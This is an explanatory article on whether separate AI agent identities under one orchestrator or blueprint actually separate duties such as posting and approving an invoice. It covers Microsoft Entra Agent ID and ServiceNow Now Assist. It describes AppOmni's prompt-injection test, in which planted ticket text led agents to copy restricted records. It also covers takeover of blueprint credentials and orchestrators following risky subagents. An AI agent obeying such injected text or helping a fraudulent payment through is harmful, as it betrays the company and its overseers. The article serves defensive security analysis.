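# Separate AI agent identities under one orchestrator and whether they separate duties

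## Separation of duties and why two agent accounts may be one party

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. For example, one clerk enters a supplier's invoice and another employee approves the payment. The second employee can catch the clerk's mistakes, and a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice to get a false invoice paid.

Companies can now hand such steps to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads incoming material, decides what to do and acts through other software. To separate duties, a company can give one account to the agent that prepares or enters a transaction (the initiator) and another to the agent whose consent the transaction needs (the approver), so that the accounting system records two names. But the same software may start both agents, choose what each one reads and run them on the same model.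 If one party or one fault can still determine both decisions, the duties are separate in name only.

### Where the rule comes from

Separation of duties is centuries older than computing. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) takes as its model the Three Departments of historical China, where a Secretariat drafted measures, a Chancellery reviewed them and a Department of State Affairs carried them out.

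*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave an early statement of separation of duties for computers. It called the idea separation of privilege and listed it as one of eight design principles for protecting stored data. The principle is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. The designer can keep the two keys apart and give them to "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so that no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" can open the lock. The paper's examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

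That list includes programs as well as individuals, so the principle allows software to hold a key. The benefit depends on the keyholders being "distinct". If one person carries both keys on the same ring, a single thief can steal them and open the box, even though the lock takes two keys.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of the rule into computer security with a paper comparing military and commercial policy. Military policy mostly protected secrets, while businesses worried more about false entries in their books. Clark and Wilson split a purchase into steps (ordering, receiving the goods, receiving the invoice and paying) and gave each step to a different person, so that the books would match the stockroom unless those people conspired. The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, documented in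 the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was called the National Bureau of Standards when the workshop took place.

The rule is now control AC-5 in Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and then to define access authorisations that support the separation. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk that someone acts maliciously "without collusion". NIST recommends dividing functions among "different individuals or roles" and ensuring that staff who administer access control do not also administer audit. It also advises organisations to consider all their systems, because a violation can span several of them.

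Separation of duties relies on the assumption that two accounts belong to two parties, who would have to collude. This usually holds for human staff. Each account belongs to a different person, who can remember earlier events, phone someone to check and lose a job over fraud, so a thief who wants both signatures must recruit or fool both people. The computer, however, checks only the accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations, which makes it the unit of accountability. They called a principal used by several individuals a "protection group", but had no term for several principals controlled by one party, which happens among human users when someone has a colleague's password.

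AC-5 leaves the reverse case partly open. An assessor who stops at the words "or roles" could pass two agents with one controller, because each has its own role. The words about collusion and the advice to look at whole systems count against passing them. NIST is stricter about software elsewhere in the catalogue. For redundant filters that inspect files passing between security domains, it defines independence as a different code base, different supporting libraries and separate system processes. Two JPEG filters, for example, would use different vendors' JPEG libraries. AC-5 contains no such test, presumably because its drafters had people in mind.

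### The parts of an agent platform

Microsoft's *AI agent adoption*, a guide for companies, divides an agent into five components. The model is the neural network that takes in text and produces the next step as text. Instructions set the agent's scope and limits. Retrieval supplies documents and records for the task. Actions, more often called tools, are the functions the agent can call, such as "create invoice" or "release payment". Memory stores the conversation and the state of the work.

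Several agents can easily share two of these components, instructions and memory. Developers who need a dozen agents may build every agent's instructions from one prompt template, inserting each agent's role into the same text. A memory store is shared when more than one agent reads it and at least one of them can write to it. If one agent writes a mistaken note there, another agent that reads it treats it as fact.

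An agent identity is the account that other systems use to recognise an agent, grant it permissions and log its actions. In many deployments this is a service account, which Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes as a static identity with credentials and permissions. A credential is a secret, such as a password or key, that software uses to sign in to the account.

The orchestrator is the software that decides which agent runs, when, and with what input. A language model often drives the orchestrator too. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several instances of a language model with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code. By that definition, two agents may be two conversations with one model.

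Several common designs make the agents share even more. In the group chat pattern described by Microsoft (2026), agents work in one shared conversation thread, while a manager component selects who speaks next and decides when the exchange ends. A Microsoft training page presents the "maker-checker loop", in which one agent proposes and another critiques, as a special case of this pattern. The checker therefore reads the same thread as the maker and gets its turn from the same manager. In Microsoft sample code, a copywriter and a reviewer use the same model client, the object through which a program reaches a model, and differ only in their name, description and a few sentences of instructions.

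Microsoft wrote that sample for marketing slogans, where a second pass under different instructions can help and a bad result does little harm. The same few lines of code would also create one agent that posts invoices and another that approves them.

### An invoice with changed bank details

Suppose a supplier's invoice for $48,000 arrives by email with new bank details. An orchestrator writes a short summary with the supplier's name, the amount, the order number and the account to pay. It gives the summary to the posting agent, which signs in to the accounting system under its own account and enters the invoice. The orchestrator then gives the same summary to the approving agent, which signs in under a second account and approves the invoice. The accounting system prevents the posting account from approving and the approving account from posting, and its log shows two identities acting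 in the right order.

Suppose also that a thief sent the invoice, and that the summary gives the new account number without mentioning that it differs from the one on file. The approver can follow its instructions and still find nothing wrong, because its evidence path (the chain of systems through which a fact reaches the agent that relies on it) runs through the same summary as the initiator's.

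A single accident, deception or breach of trust, the three dangers that Saltzer and Schroeder named, can get a bad payment through both steps here. If the orchestrator misreads a digit of the account number, both agents receive the wrong digit. If a forged invoice fools the orchestrator, it reaches both agents as an ordinary payment. The invoice could also carry a prompt injection, which is text placed in data that an agent reads and then follows as an instruction, and the orchestrator's summary could pass it on to both agents. An employee who can edit the orchestrator's configuration can push a payment through both steps without an accomplice. None of these cases involves collusion, and the two agents need not exchange any messages.

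Human offices have a similar problem, since a manager who signs from the clerk's cover sheet has not checked the bank details either. But the manager can call the supplier on an old number without the clerk's permission. An approving agent can do so only if somebody gave it a tool for contacting the supplier and a source for the number other than the summary.

### What separate identities achieve

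The $48,000 payment is still safer with two accounts than if both agents shared one, for reasons that have little to do with whether the agents' judgements are independent.

One benefit of separate identities is attribution. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft advises companies to give every agent a dedicated identity with a named owner and a written purpose, so that an investigator can establish what happened, under what authority, and what changed. Microsoft says that secrets shared by several agents "erase accountability" and make revocation slow and incomplete. With two accounts, the company can see which agent approved the invoice and can disable that agent while the other continues posting. Okta, which sells identity software, wants the record to include the human too. In its demonstration, a security analyst directed an agent to investigate a server, and the access token carried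 both the analyst's identity and the agent's.

Separate accounts also allow least privilege, the principle that every program should run with the smallest set of permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it because it limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs an auditor has to examine after a misuse. It also helps with agents because a permission check does not depend on what the model has read. A posting agent without permission to approve invoices cannot approve one, even if the invoice contains instructions to do so. In Okta's demonstration, testers asked the agent to analyse a map of a process's memory, a task outside its remit. The model agreed to try after a few attempts at persuasion, but the operating system's policy blocked the command. This is one vendor's account of its own laboratory test, and it gives no failure rates.

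Separate credentials also limit the damage when one is stolen. Okta points out that the damage from a shared credential grows with every agent that uses it, because one exposed configuration file opens every system the credential reaches. A thief who steals only the posting agent's credential can enter false invoices but must still get them past the approver. This gives more protection than a single account would, though how much depends on the approver.

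Microsoft's *Single agent or multiple agents*, part of its Cloud Adoption Framework, advises customers to use several agents where work crosses security and compliance boundaries, so that a breach stays within one agent's boundary. Its example is financial services, where firms often need one agent to prepare transactions and another to check them. Microsoft describes this division as "enforcing separation of duties through architecture".

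This is right about permissions, but as a claim about duties it assumes that the validating agent would notice the preparing agent's mistakes, or would refuse what an intruder had made the preparing agent do. The architecture in the article ensures neither. Microsoft recommends that a workflow coordinate the agents and maintain context across their boundaries, which puts preparer and validator under common direction. For cases without a compliance boundary, the article also advises against assuming that a planner, a reviewer and an executor need to be different agents, because one agent that switches personas can often play all the parts. That is sensible advice about cost, but it means that calling an agent a "reviewer" does not show whether it is independent.

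Stricter account checks would not solve this problem. In its July guidance, Microsoft tells designers to have each downstream system re-check roles and permissions on every call rather than trust the orchestrator implicitly. The accounting system in the invoice example does this, and the check passes because the approving account has the right to approve. The check would stop the posting account from approving, but it would not detect that a bank account number belongs to a thief.

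### What the two agents may still share

*Agentic Separation of duties*, from the technology newsletter ctoadvisor, describes a company that deploys one agent to write code, one to review it, one to approve its release and one to audit the controls. According to the article, if all four run on the same model, orchestration layer, permissions and retrieval system, the company has only an "illusion of separation of duties". The article compares the agents to an internal quality team that has absorbed the builders' deadlines and blind spots, and it recommends different models and owners as well as different roles. Jing quotes an industry analysis that makes a related complaint, that humans cannot approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other".

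The newsletter post is an opinion piece and contains no measurements. A list of shared parts shows where a common-mode failure could begin, but not how often one would happen. In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes several supposedly separate components fail. Saltzer and Schroeder were similarly cautious about their principle of least common mechanism, under which designers should minimise any mechanism that more than one user shares and all users depend on. They offered their principles as warnings, and treated a violation as a reason to review the design carefully and make sure that the trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

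A shared dependency, in the same spirit, is anything whose failure or capture can affect both the initiator and the approver. In the invoice example there may be seven:

- Credential: if one secret can open both accounts, whoever steals it can post the invoice and approve it.
- Administrator: a person who controls both accounts can give either agent the other's permissions, or sign in as each of them in turn.
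- Orchestrator: the software that calls both agents can withhold a fact from both, or call the approver again and again until it consents.
- Memory: a false note that the supplier has confirmed its new bank details will mislead every agent that reads it.
- Input: two agents that see only one summary of the invoice will both miss whatever the summary leaves out.
- Prompt template: a standing instruction to treat the details on the latest invoice as current makes the same bad rule govern posting and approval.
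- Model: two agents that run on one model may misread the same document in the same way, or give in to the same manipulative text.

Some of these dependencies are easier to find than others. NIST names account management, access control and identity management as the means of enforcing AC-5, and an auditor who examines those has a fair chance of discovering a common credential or a common administrator. Saltzer and Schroeder described how to check for a common administrator, using an example user called O'Hara. The auditor asks whether O'Hara can open a file, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may open it, then whether O'Hara can change who controls that list, and so on. The other five dependencies might not appear in any table of permissions, so the auditor has to trace how the payment was made, from the supplier's email to the approval.

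## Separate identities with one credential in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory service in which companies keep the accounts of their staff and software. Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents and gives each agent an account with its own name, permissions and log entries. A company could create one account for the agent that posts invoices and another for the agent that approves them. But both accounts can depend on a single credential, and anyone who controls it can sign in as either agent.

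### Blueprints and agent identities

Each organisation has its own section of the directory, called a tenant. Agent ID adds four kinds of object to it:

- Blueprint: the template for one type of agent. It holds the type's name, its settings and its credentials.
- Blueprint principal: the blueprint's account in a particular tenant. It creates agent identities, and the audit log records that work under its name.
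- Agent identity: the account of one agent, to which other systems grant permissions.
- Agent user: an optional user account paired with a single agent identity, for an agent that needs a mailbox or a place in a Teams channel.

Microsoft illustrates the model with a "Sales Assistant Agent" that a company deploys separately for North America, South America and startups. These agents do the same job for different teams, so a common template suits them. An initiator and an approver, however, have different jobs, and the approver is supposed to be able to stop the initiator.

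### How an agent signs in

An agent needs an access token to use another system. This is a short-lived digital pass that names the account acting. Microsoft describes how software obtains one for an agent that works without a signed-in user:

1. The software sends Entra the blueprint's ID and credential, together with the ID of the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns an exchange token, which is good only for requesting another token.
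2. The software presents the exchange token on behalf of that agent identity and names the system it wants to reach. Entra returns an access token for the agent identity.

Signing in as an agent user takes one more request, which presents both earlier tokens.

An agent's ID is a label rather than a secret. To sign in as the approving agent instead of the posting agent, the software repeats the two requests with the approving agent's ID and the same credential. Nothing in the exchange identifies the model or the code that will use the token.

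The blueprint's credential can be a secret string, a certificate or a managed identity, which is an account that Microsoft's cloud attaches to a running service. Microsoft recommends managed identities for production because there is then no secret to store. A thief can't copy a secret from a configuration file, but any software that can use the managed identity can still request a token for every agent under the blueprint.

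Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about where the credentials are. On its page about blueprints, Microsoft writes that agents made from one blueprint each have their "own identity, credentials, and permissions". Taken literally, this would give the posting agent and the approving agent a secret each. But later on that page Microsoft places the credentials on the blueprint, and on its page about agent identities it writes that these identities "don't have credentials of their own".

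Outside tests support the second account. In 2026 Compass Security, a security-testing firm, tried to add credentials directly to agent identities and blueprint principals but could not. The sentence about each agent's own credentials is therefore wrong if it refers to the secrets used to sign in. Each agent gets its own access tokens, which may be what the writer meant.

### What control of one blueprint gives

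Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a series by the research team of a company that sells security monitoring, concludes that an attacker who takes over a blueprint controls all of its agent identities. A blueprint can have up to 250 of these per tenant, each with its own permissions and perhaps an agent user, while an ordinary application registered in Entra has one account per tenant. The conclusion follows directly from the sign-in procedure and does not depend on how often such attacks happen.

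The design does prevent one kind of attack. Nobody can add a credential to an agent identity, so an attacker who gains control of the posting agent's account cannot add a secret there for later use and would have to get access to the blueprint instead.

Agents under one blueprint can also share permissions. An agent inherits a permission from the blueprint if the blueprint lists it as inheritable and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal. Datadog describes these as delegated permissions, which an agent uses on behalf of a signed-in user. In one of Compass's demonstrations, an agent identity also inherited a permission it could use without a signed-in user.

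Entra adds inherited permissions when it issues a token but does not list them on the agent identity. Suppose an administrator grants the right to approve invoices at the blueprint level, intending it for the approving agent. If the right is inheritable, the posting agent receives it too, and an auditor who looks only at the posting agent's own permissions will not find it. The auditor also has to check the blueprint's settings and the blueprint principal's permissions.

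A software vendor can also publish a blueprint from its own tenant, and customers can then create agents from it in theirs. The vendor keeps the credential, and Datadog points out that customers can neither see nor manage it. If a customer's posting and approving agents both come from one vendor's blueprint, the vendor can act as both, and so can anyone who breaks into the vendor's tenant.

### Shared identities in Microsoft Foundry

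According to Microsoft's documentation, all unpublished agents in a project on Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building agents, share one agent identity. If a developer connects an unpublished posting agent and an unpublished approving agent to the accounting system through that identity, the system treats them as one account. It cannot give posting rights to one agent and approval rights to the other, and no one can tell from its log which agent acted.

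Microsoft presents the shared identity as a convenience during early experiments, when agents tend to need the same permissions. It warns customers to treat that identity as a "broader blast radius" and advises them to publish any agent that needs tighter controls or separate auditing. Publishing gives the agent its own identity and blueprint, and the company must then assign the agent's permissions again.

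Two published agents therefore have two blueprints, but these could still share one credential. Foundry uses the project's managed identity to authenticate the project's default blueprint. Microsoft does not specify whether a published agent's blueprint trusts the same managed identity. If both agents' blueprints trust it, software with access to it could sign in as either agent. A company that relies on publishing to separate duties should therefore check which identity each blueprint trusts.

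The accounting system's rules could also undo the separation. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site suggests that a service receiving calls from Foundry agents keep a list of trusted IDs, which may include the shared project identity and the agents' individual ones. If the accounting system let every ID on such a list approve invoices, any unpublished agent in the project could approve one.

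### The invoice under one blueprint and under two

Suppose the company with the $48,000 invoice puts both agents under one blueprint. A single server runs the orchestrator and the two agents, and it can use the blueprint's credential. After the posting agent enters the invoice, the server requests a token for the approving identity and sends the approval.

Another program on that server, or a thief with a copy of the credential, could request the same token and approve the invoice without the approving agent ever running. The accounting system would still record the approval under the approving agent's name.

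The two agents can be separated further if the finance systems team owns the posting agent's blueprint and runs that agent on its own server, while the internal control team does the same for the approving agent. The two blueprints use different credentials, and the posting server cannot obtain a token for the approving identity because that identity belongs to the other blueprint. A thief who takes over the posting server must also break into the approving server or get the approving agent to accept a false invoice.

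An auditor could easily miss the difference between these arrangements:

| Record | One blueprint | Separate blueprints, owners and hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting system's log | One identity posts and another approves | One identity posts and another approves |
| Entra's logs | Both identities have the same blueprint ID | Each identity has a different blueprint ID |
| Access review | Two agents, each with a sponsor | Two agents, each with a sponsor |
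| Blueprint owners | The same people can sign in as both agents | Each team can sign in as its own agent |

The blueprint ID is the most useful of these clues. Microsoft includes it in Entra's audit entries so administrators can trace an agent identity to its blueprint. Compass found that the access token also identifies the parent blueprint, so the accounting system could in principle compare the two agents' blueprints before accepting an approval. But different blueprint IDs do not prove the agents are separate, because one person may own both blueprints or one server may run both agents.

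An access review is a periodic check on whether an account should keep its access. Microsoft recommends that each agent's sponsor confirm every 6 to 12 months that the agent is still needed and properly configured. The sponsor answers for the agent's business purpose, while the owner manages its settings and credentials. Every blueprint and agent identity must have a sponsor at creation, but owners are optional.

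The head of accounts payable might sponsor the posting agent and the financial controller the approving agent. Each sponsor could truthfully confirm that their agent is needed and has the right permissions, even though one engineer owns the blueprint behind both agents. The reviewer would have to look up the blueprint's owners and credentials to notice this.

Two agents with different sponsors can also end up with the same one. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, when a sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically transfers the sponsorship to their manager. If the head of accounts payable and the controller both report to the finance director and both leave, the director becomes the sponsor of both agents.

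### What an administrator can do

Compass tested different roles, kinds of ownership and software permissions to find out who can change agent accounts. In about 460 tests, 60 of the attempted changes succeeded. Blueprint owners and holders of two built-in roles, Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator, could make every blueprint change Compass tried, including adding a credential. Sponsors could only add other sponsors. Compass did this work in about two weeks and cautioned that Microsoft may change some of the behaviour.

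An owner of the invoice blueprint could therefore add a new credential, sign in as the posting agent to enter a false invoice, and sign in as the approving agent to approve it. The owner would not need an accomplice or have to deceive either agent. In Compass's demonstration of this method, a tester acting as a blueprint owner added a credential, signed in as an agent with powerful permissions, and used those permissions to make the owner a Global Administrator of the whole tenant.

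Separate blueprints with different owners would prevent an owner of one blueprint from acting as both agents, but not an Agent ID Administrator, who can add credentials to both. The auditor should also apply Saltzer and Schroeder's check for indirect control and ask who can change the list of owners, since an existing owner can add others. Datadog adds that some applications have permission to change blueprint credentials and could take over any blueprint in the tenant.

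Companies can divide the administrators' work too. In Microsoft's (2026) process for autopilots, one kind of Foundry agent, a developer builds and publishes the blueprint, a tenant administrator approves it, and a manager runs each agent. This puts a second person between building an agent and using it, but does not by itself give an initiator and an approver different credentials.

Nair (2026) reported in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* that from 4 November 2026 employees without an administrator role could register blueprints by default. Administrators can switch this off, as Redmond (2026) also explained in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*. The change gives these employees no power over existing blueprints, but it means an auditor can no longer assume that an administrator set up the blueprint behind a pair of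 agents.

Nair also reported, however, that the new rules require an administrator to explicitly grant a blueprint principal permission to create new agent identities. Compass had found that every blueprint principal could create them, even where no administrator had visibly granted that permission.

When an intruder or dishonest owner adds a credential, Entra records the addition in its audit log, and Datadog recommends that security teams monitor for it. Someone who changes the orchestrator's configuration may leave no such record in Entra. In the single-server arrangement, the orchestrator can already sign in as both agents, so this person only has to make it send an approval after every posting. Entra's sign-in log would show the usual server requesting the usual tokens. The change would appear in the orchestrator's own change history, if the company keeps one. Microsoft recommends storing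 agent configurations in source control, where colleagues can review each change.

Moving the approving agent to another team's server would stop the orchestrator from signing in as the approver. But if the orchestrator still prepared the approver's input, the person who configures the orchestrator could decide what the approver reads.

### How many blueprints to use

Sharing a blueprint lets an administrator manage every agent under it at once. If a type of agent misbehaves, the administrator can disable its blueprint to prevent all of those agents from signing in. The administrator can also apply one access policy to all of them or withdraw a permission from all of them. The company can still disable the posting agent alone and read its log entries separately.

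Recent additions strengthen that control. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists preview policies that require periodic reconfirmation of agents and a minimum number of sponsors. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends just-in-time access to AI agents, so that an agent holds a privilege only for the task at hand. An approving agent could then hold its approval rights for less time, but anyone with the blueprint's credential could still sign in as that agent while it held them.

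Agent ID lets a company put the two agents under separate blueprints. Microsoft's planning guide recommends one blueprint per trust boundary, meaning a group of systems in which a single break-in could compromise everything. It calls for separate blueprints where a stolen credential "must not spread to peer agents", which fits an initiator and an approver well.

A customer could still follow the guide and choose a single blueprint. The guide treats distinct responsibilities as a reason for more agent identities but does not list them as a reason for more blueprints, and it explicitly rules out separate auditing as a reason for more blueprints. In a companion article, Microsoft recommends one blueprint with several identities for agents that work in sequence, when one team builds them and runs them in the same environment. Its example is a retail system that looks up stock, compares products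 and checks suppliers. An invoice system in which one agent posts invoices and the next approves them has the same structure, but the consequences of one party controlling both agents are much more serious.

Microsoft leaves the customer to decide whether agents should share a blueprint, describing the trust boundary as a matter of "application threat-modeling". For the invoice, the customer would have to treat its own engineers and administrators as possible threats, as well as outside thieves. Having one team and one runtime, usually a reason to share a blueprint, would then be a reason to split it.

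Google Cloud, by contrast, gives each agent its own credential and states that other accounts cannot impersonate an agent identity. Under that design, the posting agent's credential would not give access to the approving agent's account. The company would still have to check whether one administrator could change the code or instructions of both agents.

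## Separate agents with one orchestrator and shared records in ServiceNow Now Assist

Separate credentials stop one agent from signing in as another, but an agent does not need another agent's credentials if it can give that agent a task. AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, demonstrated this in 2025 on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Companies use ServiceNow to run internal services such as IT help desks, where employees report problems by opening tickets.

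One agent in the test sorted help-desk tickets and the other edited records, so they were not an initiator and an approver. Although they had different jobs and tools, text from a user with few rights caused both to act on that user's behalf.

### How the agents find each other

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, described two background components. An engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks to them. When the engine needs an agent for a task, an orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. ServiceNow's documentation uses the name AI Agent Orchestrator for both jobs.

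According to AppOmni, agents could recruit each other if three conditions held, and the default settings met all three:

- Model: the language model had to support agent discovery. Both of the models that customers could choose did so.
- Team: the agents had to belong to one team. ServiceNow grouped agents automatically when a customer deployed them to the same chat assistant.
- Discoverability: each agent had to be marked as discoverable, which happened when the customer published it.

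Under a fourth default, a recruited agent ran with the privileges of the user who had started the interaction, unless the customer configured it otherwise.

Two departments could publish agents to the same assistant for unrelated purposes, and the orchestrator could then use either agent to finish the other's work without anyone deciding that the two should work together.

### The test with a help-desk ticket

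Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One could read and summarise tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also set up a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's.

That user opened a ticket containing a prompt injection. When the administrator later asked the first agent to process the ticket, the agent followed the injected instructions and recruited the second agent. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email out the contents of records.

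Every permission check worked as designed. The system denied the attacker access to the restricted ticket but gave the second agent access because that agent was acting for an administrator. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a party without a permission gets a more privileged program to do what the party cannot. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the older example of a phone app that isn't allowed to see the user's location but gets it through the system settings app. The paper reports that messages between agents make the same kind of attack possible.

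AppOmni did not publish a success rate, and it sells a product that detects such attacks. *AI Agents*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, classes the work as risk research rather than an incident. The attack also worked only if agents could use their tools without a person confirming each action.

An initiator could recruit an approver in the same way. A posting agent that reads a supplier's planted text could ask for an agent able to approve invoices, and the orchestrator could find the approver. The test doesn't show whether the approver would agree, because the record-editing agent's job was to carry out requests, not to refuse some of them as an approver must.

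### ServiceNow's reply and later changes

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it revised its documentation to explain the risk more clearly, as The Hacker News, a security news site, also reported. Because the recruitment followed the platform's rules, each customer was left to choose safer settings. Costello also found a flaw that broke those rules by letting someone who had not signed in impersonate a user. ServiceNow responded to that flaw by updating most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026).

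Customers now have more of those settings. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* described user identities for agents in September 2025, before AppOmni's article. A customer can run an agent as a "dynamic user", which uses the identity of whoever invoked it, or as an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, described role masking, a control added in December 2025 that restricts a dynamic user to an approved subset of the invoking person's roles.

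In 2026 ServiceNow also changed who can start an agent. According to its *Now Assist AI Agents release notes*, newly activated systems deny access to any agent unless an administrator has written a rule allowing it. Customers who upgrade an existing system have to opt in to this restriction.

These controls would have stopped only part of the attack. Role masking could have prevented a record-editing agent from making anyone an administrator. It probably would not have prevented the copying, because an agent that manages tickets needs permission to read and change them. The new access rule would not have helped either, because the person who started the first agent was an administrator who was allowed to do so.

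Agents still use a borrowed identity by default. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, advises customers to keep that default unless they have a specific need for a dedicated account. The March 2026 release notes mention no change to automatic teams or discoverability, so customers should check both on their own systems.

AppOmni recommends splitting agents into teams that each serve one task, and running powerful tools in supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action first. However, ServiceNow documents a system property, off by default, that makes whole workflows run autonomously even if they contain tools meant to be supervised. An administrator who turned on this single setting could remove human review from both posting and approval at once.

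### Two agent names and one person's permissions

If the company with the $48,000 invoice builds its posting and approving agents on this platform and keeps the default identity, both agents act as the clerk who starts the workflow. In Entra, each agent had its own account. ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* describes logs that show administrators individual agent names as a record of who approved an action. The log could name the approving agent even though the permission to approve came from the clerk.

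One merit of the default is that the human separation of duties carries over to the agents. If the clerk may post invoices but not approve them, an approving agent that runs under the clerk's identity cannot approve them either. This separation fails when the workflow is started by a finance manager who can both post and approve invoices.

Dedicated accounts remove that problem but create another. ServiceNow gives the example of an agent with elevated roles that succeeds "even when invoked by a user with lower privileges". A clerk who isn't allowed to approve anything could then start a workflow in which an agent gives the approval. That is acceptable if the agent checks each request independently, but if it approves whatever the workflow sends, the clerk can in effect approve requests.

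ServiceNow requires the user who starts a workflow, or the dedicated account it runs under, to satisfy the access rules of every agent and tool assigned to the workflow, even those a particular run never uses. A company that puts its posting and approval agents in one workflow must therefore allow a single user or account to call both.

According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, the platform first compares the caller's roles with the workflow's rules, then the workflow's roles with the agent's rules, and then the agent's roles with the tool's rules. Because all of these checks concern roles, a planted instruction passes them if the agents that carry it out have the right roles.

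### What the orchestrator decides

An orchestrator that controls both agents can determine whether the approver runs at all. ServiceNow's orchestrator is responsible for executing tasks in the correct sequence. If an orchestrator skips the approver, the invoice stays unpaid when the accounting system itself requires approval from a second account, but is paid without approval when that approval is only a step in the orchestrator's plan.

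The orchestrator may also choose the approver. When a workflow has more than about eight to ten agents available, ServiceNow's "dynamic orchestrator" picks which ones to consider. A company might have one approver for routine invoices and a stricter one for changed bank details. If the orchestrator classed the thief's invoice as routine, it would send it to the less strict approver, and the log would still show a genuine approval.

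Finally, the orchestrator influences what information the approver receives. In ServiceNow's design, it lets agents share information, retrieves missing context from users, and helps agents that get stuck. An approver that needs to check a doubtful bank account might therefore send its query to the same software that supplied the account number.

All of this can change while the accounts stay the same. In 2026 ServiceNow made GPT-5.4 the orchestrator's default model for customers who use Azure OpenAI. An access review would show the same agents with the same roles before and after such an upgrade, even if the orchestrator had begun to call the approver less often or send it less information.

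### How orchestrators use checks in practice

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, measured how orchestrators distribute work and checking. In each task, an orchestrator had four subagents. The researchers gave one subagent a risky goal, such as carrying out an attack hidden in a file, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so it had to decide which subagent would act, which would check, and whose advice to follow.

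The study covered 27,826 valid runs. Eight models served as orchestrators under three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents. A separate language model graded the runs, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96.

In most tasks, no independent check took place before the orchestrator's chosen subagent acted:

| Harness | A safer answer reached the orchestrator | Independent check before action | Risk spread |
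|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 65.6% | 46.8% | 26.4% |
| Pi | 51.3% | 37.0% | 29.4% |
| OpenClaw | 20.0% | 19.0% | 34.1% |

The harnesses ran different sets of models, which may explain some of the gap. The orchestrator's model also made a large difference within a single harness. Under OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 checked before acting in 62.7% of tasks, and the risk spread in 10.2%. With Minimax-M2.5, those figures were 7.5% and 56.8%. Other differences between the models may also have affected how often the risk spread, so these figures do not isolate the effect of checking.

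The timing of a correction also mattered. In runs where all four subagents answered and some evidence contradicted an answer, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so after. Payments are similar because a company may be unable to recover money that has already left its account.

In runs where another subagent contradicted the risky one, orchestrators still followed the risky advice or let the risky subagent act 72.0% of the time on average. These runs were a small part of the total. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction.

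In the benchmark, a subagent that objected could not block an action, and the orchestrator could overrule it and authorise another subagent to act. The 72% therefore does not measure the chance that a bad invoice gets past an approver. If an accounting system requires the approver's consent, the orchestrator cannot overrule an objection, although it could still try again with different wording or another approver. The finding applies more directly to a company where the approving agent only gives the orchestrator its opinion and the orchestrator decides whether to release the payment.

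Labels affected which subagent the orchestrator chose. When the researchers reversed the labels showing which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky answer in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%.

When Mao and colleagues tested one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, proving that the labels were genuine did not reduce harm. The score for harm at the end of a task, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 17.6 to 24.1 under OpenCode, from 20.6 to 23.4 under Pi, and from 16.7 to 16.9 under OpenClaw. The researchers argue that proof makes a label more credible without making the agent's answer any safer. Similarly, verifying an approving agent's account does not make its approval any safer.

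### One record that both agents read

The ticket in AppOmni's test was an ordinary record with a field that an outsider could fill in. Invoices, supplier profiles and email threads have such fields too. Text in one of them can reach an approving agent if the posting agent reads it and passes on a request through the orchestrator, as the ticket-reading agent did, or if the approving agent opens the record itself.

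Putting the agents in separate teams, as AppOmni recommends, would close the first route but not the second. Both agents need the invoice to do their work, and a single sentence in it can address both the one that posts and the one that approves.

Even without an attacker, both agents will rely on the same mistake if a clerk mixes up two suppliers and marks the wrong one's new bank details as confirmed.

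### Memory as a shared record

Memory prolongs this problem because a false statement can remain in it after the original ticket or invoice is closed. Ji and colleagues describe an agent's memory as a specialised retrieval database, which returns stored text when it seems relevant to the current task. Anyone who can get text into that database may influence later decisions without contacting the agent again.

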